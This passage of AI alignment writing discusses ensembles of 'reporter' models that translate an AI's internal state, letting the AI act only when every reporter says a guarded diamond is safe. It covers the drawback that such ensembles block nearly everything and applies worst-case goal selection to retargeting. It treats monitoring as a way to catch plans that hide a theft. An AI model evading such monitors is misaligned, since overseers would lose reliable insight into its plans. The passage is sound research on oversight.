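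Another option is to keep all the translations that fit. Researchers could train many reporters that answer every known case correctly, and let the AI act only if they all report that the diamond is safe. If one reporter translates correctly, it will block any plan it identifies as a theft. This approach doesn't require a canonical latent or even a way to tell which reporter is right. Under this approach, the robot in the corridor would wait until some observation distinguished the two ends.

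A large enough set of reporters will block almost everything, because for nearly any new situation, some reporter that was right in all the training cases will output that the diamond is gone. Researchers can restrict the set, for example to simple functions of the AI's activity, but the correct translation might not be simple. Retargeting could use the same method by choosing the plan with the best worst-case value across the candidate goals. If one plan scores 10 and −100 under two candidate goals and another scores 3 and 2, the search would choose the second plan. This gives up the chance of a 10 and is still vulnerable to any error that all the candidates share.
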